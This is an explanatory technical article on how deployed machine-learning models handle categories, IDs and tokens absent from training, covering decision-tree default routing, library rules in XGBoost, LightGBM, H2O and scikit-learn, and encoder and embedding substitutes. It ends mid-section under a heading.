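# How deployed models handle categories, tokens and names they never saw in training

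## What is an unseen identity, and how often does a model meet one?

A machine-learning model learns from a fixed collection of records and then works on records that arrive later. Suppose a bank trained a fraud model on last month's card payments, and today a payment arrives from a merchant that registered yesterday. The payment carries an amount, a time of day and a country, each with plenty of examples in the training records. It also carries a merchant number, say 8842, which appears in no training record. The software will normally return a fraud score anyway, handling 8842 with a rule or a stored value that has nothing to do with the merchant.

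This case is ordinary in banking. *INTENT* (Kvist, Lidman Hillbom and colleagues, 2026), a public test for models that predict a customer's next action, describes a nearly identical one. A model trained on transactions up to June has to score, in July, a customer who opened an account that month and is paying a merchant absent from the training data. The paper notes that new merchants open continually.

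An *identity* is a value that names one particular thing, such as a merchant number, a user ID or a person's name. An *unseen identity* is one that a model receives in use but that never appeared in its training data. Recommender-system engineers usually call such a value "out-of-vocabulary", while people who work with tabular data call it an "unseen category" or "absent level". *Default routing* is the path or answer that a built-in rule assigns to such a value, without using any evidence about the thing it names.

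### Identities and measurements

A table of payments can hold both measurements, such as the amount, and categories, which are labels from a list, such as the country, card type or merchant number. A model trained on payments of 40 and 60 can make a reasonable prediction for a payment of 50, because the effect of an amount tends to change gradually. But merchant 8841 may be a bakery and merchant 8842 a betting site, with adjacent numbers only because they signed up one after the other. A model can therefore learn about a merchant only from that merchant's records, or from other columns that describe it, such as its line of business.

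A neural network represents each identity as an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Training typically starts from random numbers and adjusts a merchant's list whenever one of its payments comes up, so merchants with similar customers tend to end up with similar lists. An *embedding table* stores these lists, with one row for each known identity, so merchant 8842 has no row of its own. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), working largely at Meta, describe tables with tens of billions of rows in *Multi-Probe Zero Collision Hash (MPZCH)*. Unlike the distance between two merchant numbers, the distance between two rows is informative, but only where training has adjusted the rows.

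Language models also keep an embedding for each item on a fixed list. The items are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the list is called the vocabulary. *Improving Out-of-Vocabulary Handling in Recommendation Systems* (Shiao, Ju and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model has little or no chance of meeting a token outside its vocabulary, because an unfamiliar word is split into smaller pieces that are on the list. The vocabulary can still contain a token that hardly ever appeared in the training text, so that its embedding holds almost no learned information. A text can also mention a *named entity* (a person, place, organisation or product with its own name) that is new to the model, even though every piece of the name is familiar.

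An unseen identity has no training records. It is the extreme case of what engineers call the *cold start*, the period when a user, item or account has little or no history for a model to use.

An unseen identity also differs from an unseen output class. If a classifier that can name twenty bird species receives a photograph of a twenty-first, none of its possible answers is correct. The fraud model still has a correct answer available for merchant 8842, since its possible answers are still "fraud" and "not fraud". In recommendation the two can overlap, because the model has to represent the product a customer will want next and also be able to give it as an answer.

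A deployed model can also lose accuracy when all its customers and merchants are familiar, because prices rise, seasons change and people buy other things. Kvist and colleagues separated this general shift from the arrival of new identities by sorting test predictions according to whether the user, the period and the item were new. They used five public datasets of shopping and video viewing. Their main model, SASRec, is a small neural network that stores an embedding for each item and predicts the next item from the order of earlier ones. When the test moved past the end of the training period, SASRec lost 25% to 68% of its score even on items it knew. Much of that loss came from the general shift, since a rule that just predicts the user's previous item again lost 21% to 64% on three of the datasets, even though it had learned nothing that could go out of date. On items that first appeared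 after training, SASRec scored zero on all five datasets.

After the cutoff date, SASRec's scores for new users stayed within 4% of its scores for known users, because the model stores nothing about individual users and represents each one by a list of recent items. A new customer who has already done something is therefore not an unseen identity for SASRec. Whether an identity counts as unseen depends on what the model stores as well as on who or what is new.

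### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

*Situating Recommender Systems in Practice* (Schnabel, Wan and Yang, 2022) defines two settings used in recommender research. In a *transductive* setting, all the users and items in the test are known in advance. In an *inductive* setting, some are not, and the model has to work on users or items it has never seen. A setting can be inductive for users, for items, or for both, which the paper calls fully inductive. Matrix factorisation, a classic method, is transductive because it learns one embedding per user and one per item. A bank that deploys a model is in the inductive setting, whether or not it tested the model in that setting.

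The most common way to test a model is to shuffle the records, train on 80% of them and test on the other 20%. If a merchant has ten payments in the file, one that lands in the test set is from an unseen merchant only if the other nine land there too, and the chance of that is 0.2⁹, about one in two million. For a merchant with three payments, the chance is 4%. A shuffled test set therefore contains almost no unseen merchants with more than two payments. In deployment, a merchant that opens after training is unseen no matter how many payments it receives.

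Researchers often remove even the few unseen users and items that remain. A common preparation step, k-core pruning, drops users and items with fewer than *k* records. If *k* is 5, the chance in the calculation above cannot exceed 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. In *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) surveyed 517 papers and found that this kind of filtering dominates data preparation. They add that many works also filter the data after the split so that only users and items from the training set remain in the test. This can be useful because it isolates how well a model ranks items in its training data. But the resulting score doesn't measure how well the model handles new users and items, and readers can tell this only if the paper reports the filtering.

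Test splits that keep each user's events in order can also hide unseen identities. The "leave-one-out" split holds back each user's last action for the test and trains on everything before it, so every test user has a training history. Because users' last actions fall on different dates, the training data can include purchases made months after some test events. When a model is tested on a purchase made in March, its training data may already include a product launched in September. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) examined 75 papers from three conferences between 2022 and 2024. They found that 77.3% used leave-one-out splits and 16% used a single cutoff date for all users, which is the closest to deployment.

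A team can overlook unseen categories even before it splits its data. *Approaches for Novel Categories*, a textbook section, describes a model that uses a person's city to predict whether that person works in science or technology. The data contain twenty cities, and the problem arises with someone from another city. According to the section, novel categories are not an issue during training and testing, because the analyst already knows every category in the existing data. This is an accurate description of normal workflow, and it explains why a team can finish its tests without seeing what its software does with a new value.

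Shiao and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of 88 recent recommender papers test the harder, fully inductive setting. The percentage is approximate because they read it off a chart in a survey by Schnabel and colleagues. The denominator is probably wrong, because the survey covered 223 papers from 2016 to 2021 and 88 is the number from just one of its three conferences. Schnabel and colleagues give no percentage in their conclusion, but they also found that almost all approaches had only a transductive evaluation, including some that were capable of more. Four years later, Mancino and colleagues still call the transductive setting dominant.

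### Estimating the rate from the training data

An operator can get a first estimate of how often unseen identities will arrive without waiting for any. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War; Good published it in 1953. Let N be the number of training records and N₁ the number of identities that occur in them exactly once. Then

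P(the next record carries an unseen identity) ≈ N₁ / N.

If a file holds 1,000,000 payments, and 30,000 merchants appear in it exactly once, the estimate is 30,000 / 1,000,000, or 3%.

If we delete one of the million payments at random, there is a 3% chance that its merchant doesn't appear in the remaining 999,999, because 30,000 of the payments are their merchant's only one. If the next payment to arrive is like the ones already in the file, it has about the same chance of coming from an unknown merchant. This estimate doesn't require knowing how many merchants exist or how payments are distributed among them.

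Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, describe the problem as drawing coloured balls from an urn, putting each one back, and estimating the chance that the next ball has a new colour. They call that chance the *missing mass*. For N payments, the estimate's bias is known to be at most 2/(N + 1), or about two in a million for a million payments, and its random error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Both are small in files as large as those banks and shops hold, so a large error in the estimate would have another cause.

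The Good-Turing formula assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, but new merchants change that distribution. A merchant that did not exist in June had no chance of appearing once in the training file, so it adds nothing to N₁. Suppose that 5% of July's payments go to merchants that opened after training ended, and that the other 95% behave as before. Then the share of payments with an unseen merchant is 5% plus 3% of 95%, or about 7.9%, more than twice the estimate. For any business where new identities keep appearing, the Good-Turing figure is best read as a lower bound. A shuffled test set satisfies the formula's assumption almost perfectly, so it cannot reveal the other 5%.

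### Measured rates

The 3% in that example is a share of records. The share of identities can be very different, and it is not always clear which one a published figure measures. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) presents the Good-Turing estimate alongside a separate formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, which predicts how many new identities will appear in a further batch of records.

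In Meta's advertising system, unseen ads can make up a much larger share of the ads than of the impressions (occasions on which a user sees an ad). Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID*, found that half of the ads in the system at the start had left after six days and that an equal number of new ones had arrived. About half of the ads would therefore be unseen within a week for a model frozen on the first day. The most popular 0.1% of ads took 25% of impressions, the next 5.5% took 50%, and the remaining 94.4% shared the other 25%. If the new ads were all typical of that last group, they would make up half of the ads but only about 13% of the impressions, though a few popular new ads would quickly raise their share of impressions.

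For most purposes the share of records is the most useful measure, because it reflects how many decisions are affected. Xu, Jiang and Wang (2026) measured this share in *EviRec*, using 2.36 billion visits to shops, restaurants and other places in ten US cities. In an average month, 5.66% of visits went to places that had not appeared in the data before, and the highest figure for any city in any month was 20.20%. New users accounted for 36.22% of visits. "New" means absent from the earlier months of the data, so a long-established café that nobody in the sample had yet visited counts as new, as does one that opened last week. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how fast cities change, but a reasonable measure of what a model has to cope with, because a model trained on the earlier months would have no record of either café.

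Xu and colleagues also found that places seen in one month of data covered 90.22% of visits a month later and 76.24% after eight months. For a model trained only on that first month, about one visit in ten would be to an unknown place after one month, and nearly one in four after eight.

The rate of unseen identities also depends on how specific the identities are. New merchants appear often, but the codes for types of merchant rarely change. The advertising company Taboola reports in *Preparing for the Unexpected* that thousands of new items enter its recommender system every day, but far fewer new advertisers. In the benchmark data of the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), 33.69% of the items to be predicted had IDs that never occurred in training. When the same items were described by patterns based on their content, only 11.55% of the patterns were new.

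## Where does a decision tree send a category it has never seen?

Many models for tabular data consist of decision trees. When a payment comes from a merchant that was not in the training data, a rule in the software library determines which branch the payment follows, and this rule differs between libraries.

A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no tests. A payment starts at the top, and each test (a *split*) sends it left or right until it reaches a final group (a *leaf*). In the simplest version, the payment's fraud score is the share of training payments in that leaf that were fraudulent. Most deployed models combine many trees. A *random forest* trains each tree on a different random sample of the records, then averages the trees' answers or takes a vote. *Gradient boosting* builds the trees one after another, each reducing the error left by the trees before it.

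### How a tree splits on a category

A split on an amount needs only a threshold, such as 50. Every payment is either above 50 or not, even if nobody has paid that exact amount before. For a split on the merchant number, the training software must divide a list of merchants into two groups. With Q merchants there are 2^(Q−1) − 1 ways to do this, which is 7 for four merchants and 524,287 for twenty.

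Many libraries avoid the full search with a shortcut that goes back to a 1958 proof by the statistician Walter Fisher. They sort the merchants by average outcome, which for fraud is each merchant's fraud rate, and consider only the Q − 1 ways to cut the sorted list in two. The best division is always one of these if the outcome is a number or a yes or no.

Here are four merchants with invented figures:

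| Merchant | Payments | Frauds | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8801 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 8802 | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| 8803 | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| 8804 | 100 | 12 | 12% |

The best cut falls between 8802 and 8803. It puts 5 frauds in 700 payments (0.7%) on the left and 28 in 300 (9.3%) on the right.

Merchant 8842 opened yesterday, so it had no fraud rate to sort by and belongs to neither group. Its payment scores 0.7% if the software sends it left and 9.3% if the software sends it right. If the bank holds every payment that scores above 5%, whether this one goes through depends only on the software's rule for unseen categories.

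### Three ways for a category to be absent

Au (2017), in *Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors*, calls this the "absent levels" problem, a *level* being one value of a category. According to Au, a level can be absent from a split in three ways:

1. No record in the training file has the level. Merchant 8842 is an example.
2. The training file contains the level, but the random sample for one tree does not. A forest usually draws as many records as the file holds, putting each one back after drawing it, and this leaves out any given payment about 37% of the time. A merchant with a single payment is therefore absent from about 37% of the trees.
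3. The tree's sample contains the level, but earlier splits have sent all of its records down other branches. Suppose merchant 8804 has only ever taken large payments. A split on the merchant number within the small-payment branch then takes no account of 8804, and its first small payment arrives there with no side to go to.

Default routing therefore decides some predictions for familiar merchants as well as for new ones.

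### How a missing average became zero

Au studied the Fortran code of Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler, the original software for random forests, and randomForest, a package for the statistical language R. When this software sorts levels by average outcome, it stores zero as the average for an absent level. The zero doesn't affect where the software cuts the list, because an absent level has no records, but it does affect later predictions. Levels whose average is at or below the cut go left and the others go right, so an absent level goes left if the cut is zero or higher and right if it is below zero.

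The left group always predicts a lower value than the right group, because the software sorts the levels before cutting. If all training outcomes are positive, as prices are, the cut lies above zero, and every absent level goes left to the lower prediction. If all outcomes are negative, every absent level goes right to the higher prediction. Later splits can change the final prediction, but they start from a group whose average is already too low or too high.

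The direction can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a forest predicts winter temperatures at weather stations, and the training values lie between −15 °C and −2 °C. A station absent from training goes right, toward the warmer prediction. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures run from 5 to about 28, so the station goes left, toward the colder prediction.

Since version 4.6-9, randomForest has subtracted the average training outcome before fitting a regression and added it back afterwards. Zero then represents the average outcome across the whole training file, a more reasonable guess for an unknown level. But in a branch that contains only expensive cars, an absent make still goes left. Au points out that the package still has no explicit rule for absent levels.

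For a yes-or-no outcome, the software sorts levels by the share of each level's records that are in class 1. Version 4.6-12 does this whenever a category has more than ten levels. An absent level's share is stored as zero, and since no share can be negative, that level always goes left, toward class 2. Which outcome is class 2 depends only on how the outcomes are labelled.

The four merchants are too few to trigger this procedure in the package, but they illustrate its effect. If fraud is class 1, the merchants sort as in the table, and 8842 goes left and scores 0.7%. If an analyst makes "legitimate" class 1 instead, the shares become 99.5%, 99%, 92% and 88%, and the order reverses, so merchants 8803 and 8804 become the left group. Merchant 8842 still goes left, but its fraud score is now 9.3%. The swap multiplies the new merchant's score by 13 without changing any known merchant's score.

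For shorter lists of levels, the package tries every possible division, and absent levels end up on the right. It writes each division as a binary number with one digit per level, where 1 means left and 0 means right. The last digit is for level 1, so with four levels, the number 5 (0101) sends levels 1 and 3 left and levels 2 and 4 right. The number 7 (0111) differs only in sending level 2 left, so if level 2 is absent, both numbers divide the actual records in the same way. The package tries 5 first and replaces it only with a strictly better division, so it keeps 5, and level 2 goes right.

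The last level on the list also always goes right, because sending it left would produce the mirror image of a split the package already tries. Predictions for absent levels therefore lean toward the outcomes of the last level, and reordering the list can change those predictions.

If there are more than two classes and too many levels for a full search, the package tries random splits, and each absent level is equally likely to go either way. Au sees no obvious systematic bias in that case but leaves open whether this treatment is good enough.

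### Seven rules compared

Au tested the two fixed rules, Left and Right, against five alternatives. Six of the seven rules apply directly to the merchant tree:

| Rule | What happens to merchant 8842 | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Joins the group with the lower rate | 0.7% |
| Right | Joins the group with the higher rate | 9.3% |
| Majority | Joins the group with more training payments | 0.7% |
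| Random | Goes left with a 70% chance and right with a 30% chance | 0.7% or 9.3% |
| Stop | Stays at the split and gets the rate for all 1,000 payments | 3.3% |
| Distribution-based imputation | Goes both ways, with weights of 70% and 30% | 3.3% |

The remaining rule, one-hot encoding, replaces the category with one yes-or-no column per level, so that every split has a side for every payment.

Random also averages about 3.3% here over many trees. Stop and distribution-based imputation give the same score only because this tree has a single split. In a larger tree, Stop skips all tests below the split, including those on the amount or the country. Distribution-based imputation follows both branches and applies the tests in each.

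The four rules that don't always pick the same side (Majority, Random, Stop and distribution-based imputation) come from methods for missing data. The R packages rpart and gbm use Stop for missing values, and C4.5, an older tree algorithm, uses distribution-based imputation. The R package partykit uses Random by default for missing values and, according to its manual, treats levels with no training records the same way.

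Au also discusses *surrogate splits* but does not test them. For each split, the software stores a substitute test on another column that divides the records in nearly the same way, such as the merchant's country in place of its number. Hemant Ishwaran and colleagues had earlier argued that surrogate splits suit single trees better than forests. Finding substitutes for hundreds of trees is slow, and each split in a forest considers only a random selection of columns, which may not include a good substitute.

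The experiments used three small public datasets, with 1,000 repetitions on each. In every repetition, Au trained a forest and applied the first six rules to the same trees, so only the treatment of absent levels differed. One-hot encoding needed a separate forest. Each tree made predictions only for records outside its own random sample.

The first task was to predict the prices of 159 cars from 25 columns, including the make, which has 18 levels. Prices are positive, so versions of randomForest up to 4.6-7 send every absent level left. This rule's error was on average 6.2% higher than that of distribution-based imputation, the best of the four missing-data rules. That is a large gap, since for most cars fewer than 5% of the relevant trees involved an absent level. Stop was the worst of the four, and one-hot encoding was 2.2% worse than the best. Au attributes the apparently exceptional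 results of the Right rule to luck, because it tends to predict too high, which happened to help with these cars.

For a yes-or-no outcome, Au used the votes of 424 members of the US House of Representatives on a 2016 bill about Puerto Rico's debt, with party, state and two measures of ideology as predictors. "No" was class 1, so the package's default rule, Left, pushed members from absent states toward "Yes". Au measured performance by the area under two curves. The ROC area is the chance that the model ranks a random "Yes" voter above a random "No" voter. The precision-recall area reflects what share of the predicted "Yes" votes are correct as the model finds more of the real ones. Compared with the best missing-data rule, the default was 1.5% worse on the ROC area and 3.7% worse on the precision-recall area. Majority was narrowly best on the first measure, and Random was clearly best on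 the second.

Seven of these members were the only representative from their state, so a tree's sample that left one of them out also left out the state. For each of the seven, an absent level came up in more than 96% of the relevant trees. These members are the closest match in the experiments to a merchant that opened yesterday. Most other records shared their levels with several others, so the averages over all records probably understate the effect on a truly new identity.

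The third dataset describes 72 bridges in Pittsburgh, and the task was to predict which of seven types each bridge is. Bridge location has 46 levels, and on average more than half of the relevant trees met an absent level. Au measured log loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives the true type a lower probability. On average, Left was 0.7% worse than the best missing-data rule, Right was 1.9% worse and one-hot encoding was 4.5% worse. Either Majority or Random was the best missing-data rule in 999 of the 1,000 repetitions, well ahead of distribution-based imputation, which had done best on the cars. The package itself sent absent levels right for the river and the bridge's purpose, and at random for the location.

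No rule was best on all three datasets. Au also concludes that all the alternatives were better than the fixed rules, but this is wrong for the bridges dataset, where Left clearly beat one-hot encoding. The benchmark is hard to beat because Au picked the best missing-data rule separately in each repetition, which nobody can do in advance. Au recommends that software adopt Random for now, because it was competitive on all three datasets and is easy to add. These datasets are small, so the ranking may not hold for one with a million payments. The evidence that always sending unseen categories to the same side biases predictions is stronger, because it comes from the code as well as the experiments.

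### What current libraries do

XGBoost's *Categorical Data*, LightGBM's *Advanced Topics*, H2O's *Missing Values* and scikit-learn's *Ensembles* give the current rules for four widely used tools. XGBoost and LightGBM are gradient boosting libraries, while H2O and scikit-learn offer gradient boosting among other methods. The scikit-learn rules are for its faster, histogram-based version of gradient boosting.

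| Library | What it does with an unseen category |
|---|---|
| H2O | Treats it as missing. Missing values follow the direction learned in training, or the larger group if training had none |
| scikit-learn | Same as H2O |
| LightGBM | Treats it as missing |
| XGBoost | Sends an invalid code to the side of the categories that the split did not choose. Has no valid code for a new name |

H2O and scikit-learn learn which way to send missing values by trying them on each side of a split and keeping the side that fits the outcomes better. H2O justifies this on its page by assuming that values are missing for a reason. That can be sensible for blank fields, since a blank merchant number might come from a faulty terminal. But merchant 8842's number isn't blank, so the reason other numbers are blank doesn't apply to it.

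The learned direction can also depend on very few training examples. Suppose the 1,000 payments in the example were joined by three more with a blank merchant number. If none of the three was fraudulent, they fit better on the left, and 8842 scores 0.7%. A single fraud among them would make the right a better fit and raise the score to 9.6% for 8842 and every other new merchant at this split.

If the training data had no missing values, the tree sends an unseen category to the larger group. Fraud is rare, so the larger group will often be the one with less fraud, as in the example. New merchants would then start with low fraud scores, which is a poor default if fraudsters tend to use newly opened merchants.

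A LightGBM split on a category stores a list of the categories that go left, and anything outside the list goes right. XGBoost also divides categories into chosen and not chosen, so in both libraries an unknown value goes with the categories that weren't chosen. That side has the higher prediction in some splits and the lower in others, so there is no constant bias like the one Au found in randomForest. XGBoost can also split one category from all the others. If it separated merchant 8804 this way, an invalid code would join the other three merchants, whose combined fraud rate is 2.3%.

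XGBoost's documentation distinguishes a new category name from an invalid code. The software has no valid code for the new name, and the documentation recommends retraining the model as the best and simplest solution. It also suggests creating an "unknown" category during training or mapping the new value to a similar known one. The behaviour may also depend on the version. XGBoost's *3.3.0 (2026 Jun 17)* (2026) lists a fix for "out-of-vocabulary categorical encoding" but does not describe the fault. The simplest check is to pass a made-up merchant number through the installed version and look at the result.

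Another program built around the library may stop with an error instead. In *XGBOOST Predictor node on data with unseen categorical values*, a user of the data-analysis program KNIME describes training an XGBoost model on 11,000 records. When a new value appeared in one column, the program stopped with the message "Unknown categorical value", although the user wanted it to skip the row or treat the value as empty. An error makes the problem visible, but a bank can't let its payment system stop whenever a new merchant appears.

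Dataiku's *Categorical variables* describes a different approach on another data-analysis platform. When Dataiku passes unprocessed categories to XGBoost or LightGBM, it gives missing values their own category and lets the library handle unseen values. A blank merchant number and an unknown one can therefore take different paths through the tree, even if the library's own rule treats them the same way.

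Merchant columns can also have too many categories for these rules to apply. Scikit-learn's built-in treatment requires fewer categories than the number of bins it sorts values into, normally 255. According to LightGBM's documentation, treating the codes as ordinary numbers or replacing them with an embedding often works best for columns with many categories. If a team treats merchant numbers as ordinary numbers, the tree handles a new merchant like any other, because its number can be compared with any threshold. Merchant 8842 will usually take the same branches as 8841, even if one is a bakery and the other a betting site.

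### When the software mistakes one known category for another

A known category can also go to the wrong side of a split if it is given another category's number. In one reported XGBoost case, the training data contained the categories A, B, C and D, which the Python library pandas had numbered 0, 1, 2 and 3. When a single new row arrived with the value C, pandas numbered the categories from that row alone, so C became 0. XGBoost received only the number and treated it as A.

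In the fraud example, a payment from merchant 8804 that arrives by itself would get the number 0. XGBoost would treat it as a payment from 8801 and score it 0.7% instead of 9.3%. A payment from the new merchant, 8842, would also get 0 if it arrived alone, so it too would be scored on 8801's history. The fault appears when a bank scores payments one at a time. A test on a large batch can easily miss it, because if all four old merchants appear in the batch, pandas gives them the same numbers as in training.

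An earlier edition of XGBoost's *Categorical Data*, for version 2.1, warned that encoding the training and test data separately would give invalid predictions. Users had to keep the category numbering consistent themselves. LightGBM's Python package avoids the problem by matching pandas categories to those from training before converting them to numbers.

XGBoost fixed the fault for Python tables in version 3.1.0, released in September 2025. The release history in XGBoost's *3.1.3 Patch Release (Jan 08 2026)* (2026) describes a *re-coder* that saves the category names in the trained model and uses them to renumber new data. It works with text and whole-number categories and raises an error if a column's type differs between training and use. XGBoost's *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* (2026) records later fixes, in version 3.4.0, to how the re-coder handles some text and some pandas columns.

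More people now depend on the re-coder because version 3.3.0 turned on category support by default. XGBoost (2026) explained that the feature had matured and that many users already expected it to work this way. But a model saved by a version before 3.1 contains no category names, so upgrading alone does not correct its predictions.

The fix does not cover XGBoost's interfaces for R, Java and C, which do not store the category names. XGBoost's current documentation gives an example in R with the categories a, b and c, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in training. If the new data contain only a and c, R numbers them 1 and 2, and the model treats every c as a b. R users have to supply the full list of training categories each time they make a prediction.

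## What do encoders and embedding tables put in place of an unknown value?

Some decision trees can split directly on a list of merchants, but most other models need numeric inputs. An *encoder* turns each merchant ID into one or more numeric columns, while a neural network looks up an embedding for it in a table. Both the encoder and the table have to supply a value for merchant 8842, which was not in the training data.

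The table below uses the same four merchants, with 33 frauds in 1,000 payments (3.3%). In each row, a *linear model* predicts fraud from the merchant alone. It multiplies each input column by a weight and adds the results.

| Encoder | What 8842 becomes | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot, with 8801 as the reference | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5% |
| One-hot, with 8804 as the reference | 0, 0, 0 | 12% |
| One-hot, with no reference | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5.4% |
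| Integer codes | −1 | −4.3% |
| Frequency | 0 | 14.7% |
| Hashing into four buckets | The bucket of 8802 | 1% |
| Hashing into three buckets | The bucket of 8803 | 8% |
| Target encoding, lightly smoothed | 3.3% | About 3.3% |

### One-hot columns

One-hot columns hold 1 for yes and 0 for no. Merchant 8842 has no column, so its row contains only zeros. The one-hot encoder in scikit-learn stops with an error by default and writes the zeros only if the user sets it to "ignore" unknown categories.

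The meaning of the zeros depends on how the analyst set up the columns. Statisticians often drop one column, because a payment that belongs to none of the other three merchants must belong to the fourth. The dropped merchant is then the *reference level*, and its own payments have zeros everywhere. A linear model therefore treats 8842 as the reference merchant and gives both the intercept, the fixed amount it adds to every score. Changing the reference from 8801 to 8804 raises 8842's score from 0.5% to 12% without changing any known merchant's score.

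The textbook chapter *Encoding Categorical Data* shows this kind of table for house types in Ames, Iowa, with a single-family home encoded as a row of zeros. If software also encoded a new house type as all zeros, the model would price it as a single-family home.

Keeping all four columns removes the reference merchant, but then the data no longer determine the intercept, because adding one point to it and subtracting one point from each merchant's weight leaves all known scores unchanged. Training software usually chooses an intercept by penalizing large weights. A very light penalty sets the intercept to 5.4%, the plain average of the four merchants' fraud rates, and a very heavy one moves it to 3.3%, the average over all payments. Analysts normally tune this penalty to suit the known merchants, which also changes the new merchant's score.

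The machine-learning platform DataRobot does not always give new categories zeros. During training, it groups categories with fewer than five records, and any beyond a limit of 100 categories, into a column named "All Others". New categories go into that column if it exists and get zeros if it doesn't.

### Integer codes and frequencies

An integer encoder would number the four merchants 0, 1, 2 and 3, often with −1 reserved for unknown values. A linear model treats −1 as one step below merchant 8801's code of 0. In this file, fraud happens to rise with the code, by 3.8 points per step on the fitted line, so the model predicts an impossible fraud rate of −4.3% for the unseen merchant 8842. A tree sends 8842 down the same branches as 8801, because −1 is below every threshold, so its prediction is at least a possible rate.

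DataRobot gives new categories the code for missing values or for categories with little data. If training produced neither code, DataRobot creates one that resembles the least frequent training category. Here the least frequent category is 8804, which has the highest fraud rate of the four.

Frequency encoding replaces each merchant with its share of the training payments, from 0.4 for 8801 down to 0.1 for 8804. H2O's Driverless AI gives unseen categories the value 0, according to *Missing and Unseen Levels Handling* in its documentation. That value is accurate for 8842, which made up 0% of the training payments. But no training record can have a frequency of 0, so the model has to extrapolate. Smaller merchants in this file had more fraud, so the fitted line rises to a fraud rate of 14.7% at 0.

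In a file of a million payments, a merchant with a single payment has a frequency of 0.000001. A model will usually treat merchant 8842 like these one-payment merchants. This is one of the more defensible defaults, because a new merchant probably has more in common with them than with the largest merchants in the file.

### Hashing

A hash function turns any value into a number that looks random but is always the same for that value. McGinnis, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Category Encoders*, give the usual rule, in which *d* is the number of buckets:

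bucket = hash(merchant) mod *d*.

"Mod *d*" means the remainder after division by *d*. The number of columns stays at *d* however many merchants there are, but different merchants can be assigned to the same bucket, which is called a *collision*.

Suppose the hash is the merchant number itself. With four buckets, 8842 and 8802 both leave a remainder of 2, so the new merchant, 8842, gets 8802's score. With three buckets, it shares one with 8803. With six, it falls into a bucket that no known merchant uses, so training has never adjusted that bucket's weight. Real hash functions scramble the numbers first, but the result depends just as much on the number of buckets.

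*Encoding Categorical Data* hashes the 28 neighbourhoods of Ames into 16 buckets. One bucket stays empty, seven hold one neighbourhood each, and the other eight hold two to four each. So 21 neighbourhoods share a bucket with at least one other, and a new neighbourhood would have a 15 in 16 chance of landing in an occupied bucket.

The chapter lists the ability to handle new categories as an advantage of hashing. *Missing and Unseen Levels Handling* warns that FTRL, a Driverless AI model that hashes all its inputs, may make inaccurate predictions for unseen values, and recommends training data that overlap well with later data. Hashing gives merchant 8842 a valid input, but anything the model has learned about that input came from other merchants.

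### Target encoding

Target encoding replaces each merchant with an estimate of its average outcome. A merchant with few payments has an unreliable average, so the formula blends it with the average for the whole file:

encoded value = (*n* × category mean + *m* × overall mean) / (*n* + *m*).

Here *n* is the merchant's number of training payments, and *m* is a smoothing setting that works like *m* extra payments at the overall rate. With *m* = 100, merchant 8804 gets (100 × 12% + 100 × 3.3%) / 200, or about 7.7%. For merchant 8842, *n* is 0, so the formula becomes (*m* × 3.3%) / *m*, which is 3.3% for any *m* above zero. Without smoothing, the formula would give 0/0, and the software would need a separate rule.

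Most tools replace unseen categories with the overall mean. scikit-learn's *TargetEncoder* does this, and so does scikit-learn-contrib's *Target Encoder* by default, though it can also raise an error or return a missing value. Feature-engine, another Python library, returns a missing value by default and gives a warning. If the next step is a tree model, it may then send an unseen value such as 8842 down the branch it learned for missing values.

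In *Encoding Categorical Data*, a new Ames neighbourhood gets a value of 5.23 on a logarithmic scale, or about $170,000, which is a sensible guess when nothing else is known about the house. The overall mean works less well for merchants. It is an average over payments, so large merchants dominate it, and new merchants may not resemble them. It also doesn't show when evidence is lacking, because a merchant with 50,000 payments and a fraud rate of 3.3% gets the same value as merchant 8842.

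The gradient boosting library CatBoost uses a similar formula, described in CatBoost's *Transforming categorical features to numerical features*. It shuffles the training records and encodes each one using only the records before it, so that a payment's own outcome doesn't affect its encoding:

encoded value = (earlier frauds at this merchant + prior) / (earlier payments at this merchant + 1).

With no earlier payments, the result is the *prior*. The calculation is the smoothing formula with *m* = 1 and the prior in place of the overall mean. The prior is configurable, and CatBoost's *CTR settings* allows several at once. By default, CatBoost one-hot encodes categorical columns with few values, usually no more than two, but a merchant column will almost always exceed that limit.

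The documentation illustrates the formula with seven songs in three genres and a prior of 0.05. An unseen genre gets 0.05, far below the overall positive rate of four in seven. The first song of each genre in the shuffled list also gets 0.05, and one of those three has a positive outcome. The trees can therefore learn which outcome usually follows 0.05 and treat it as a marker for "no history yet". In a payment file, every merchant, whatever its size, supplies one such first payment in each shuffle. The rate the trees learn for the marker should therefore be closer to the average merchant's rate, 5.4% in the example, than to the average payment's 3.3%.

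### What an embedding table can return

An embedding table has no row for a value absent from training, such as 8842, so the software must use another vector. Shiao and colleagues describe several substitutes that recommender systems can use. A simple recommender model scores an item by multiplying the user's embedding by the item's, number by number, and adding the products.

If a new user gets a *zero vector*, its product with every item vector is zero, so all items tie and the model picks among them at random. If the model also uses other information, such as the user's country, the prediction depends only on that information.

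The *mean vector* is the average of all known users' embeddings. Because the scoring only multiplies and adds, the mean vector's score for an item equals the average of all known users' scores for that item. Every new user gets the same list of popular items, which may suit none of them well if half the users want opera and the other half want football. If more neural-network layers follow the embedding, the zero vector is no longer neutral and the mean vector no longer gives the average score.

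A *random vector* makes new users differ from one another, but the differences are meaningless. Shiao and colleagues choose the vector by hashing the user's ID, so the same user gets the same vector every time.

The *unknown row* is an extra row that all unseen identities share. It can learn only from training records that use it. Engineers usually build the list of known merchants from the training data, so every merchant in training has its own row and no record uses the unknown row. After training, the unknown row still holds its random starting numbers, or a shrunken version of them, so merchant 8842 still gets a random vector. *Approaches for Novel Categories* likewise says that an "other" category works only if it is present in the training data.

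### How many strangers share a row

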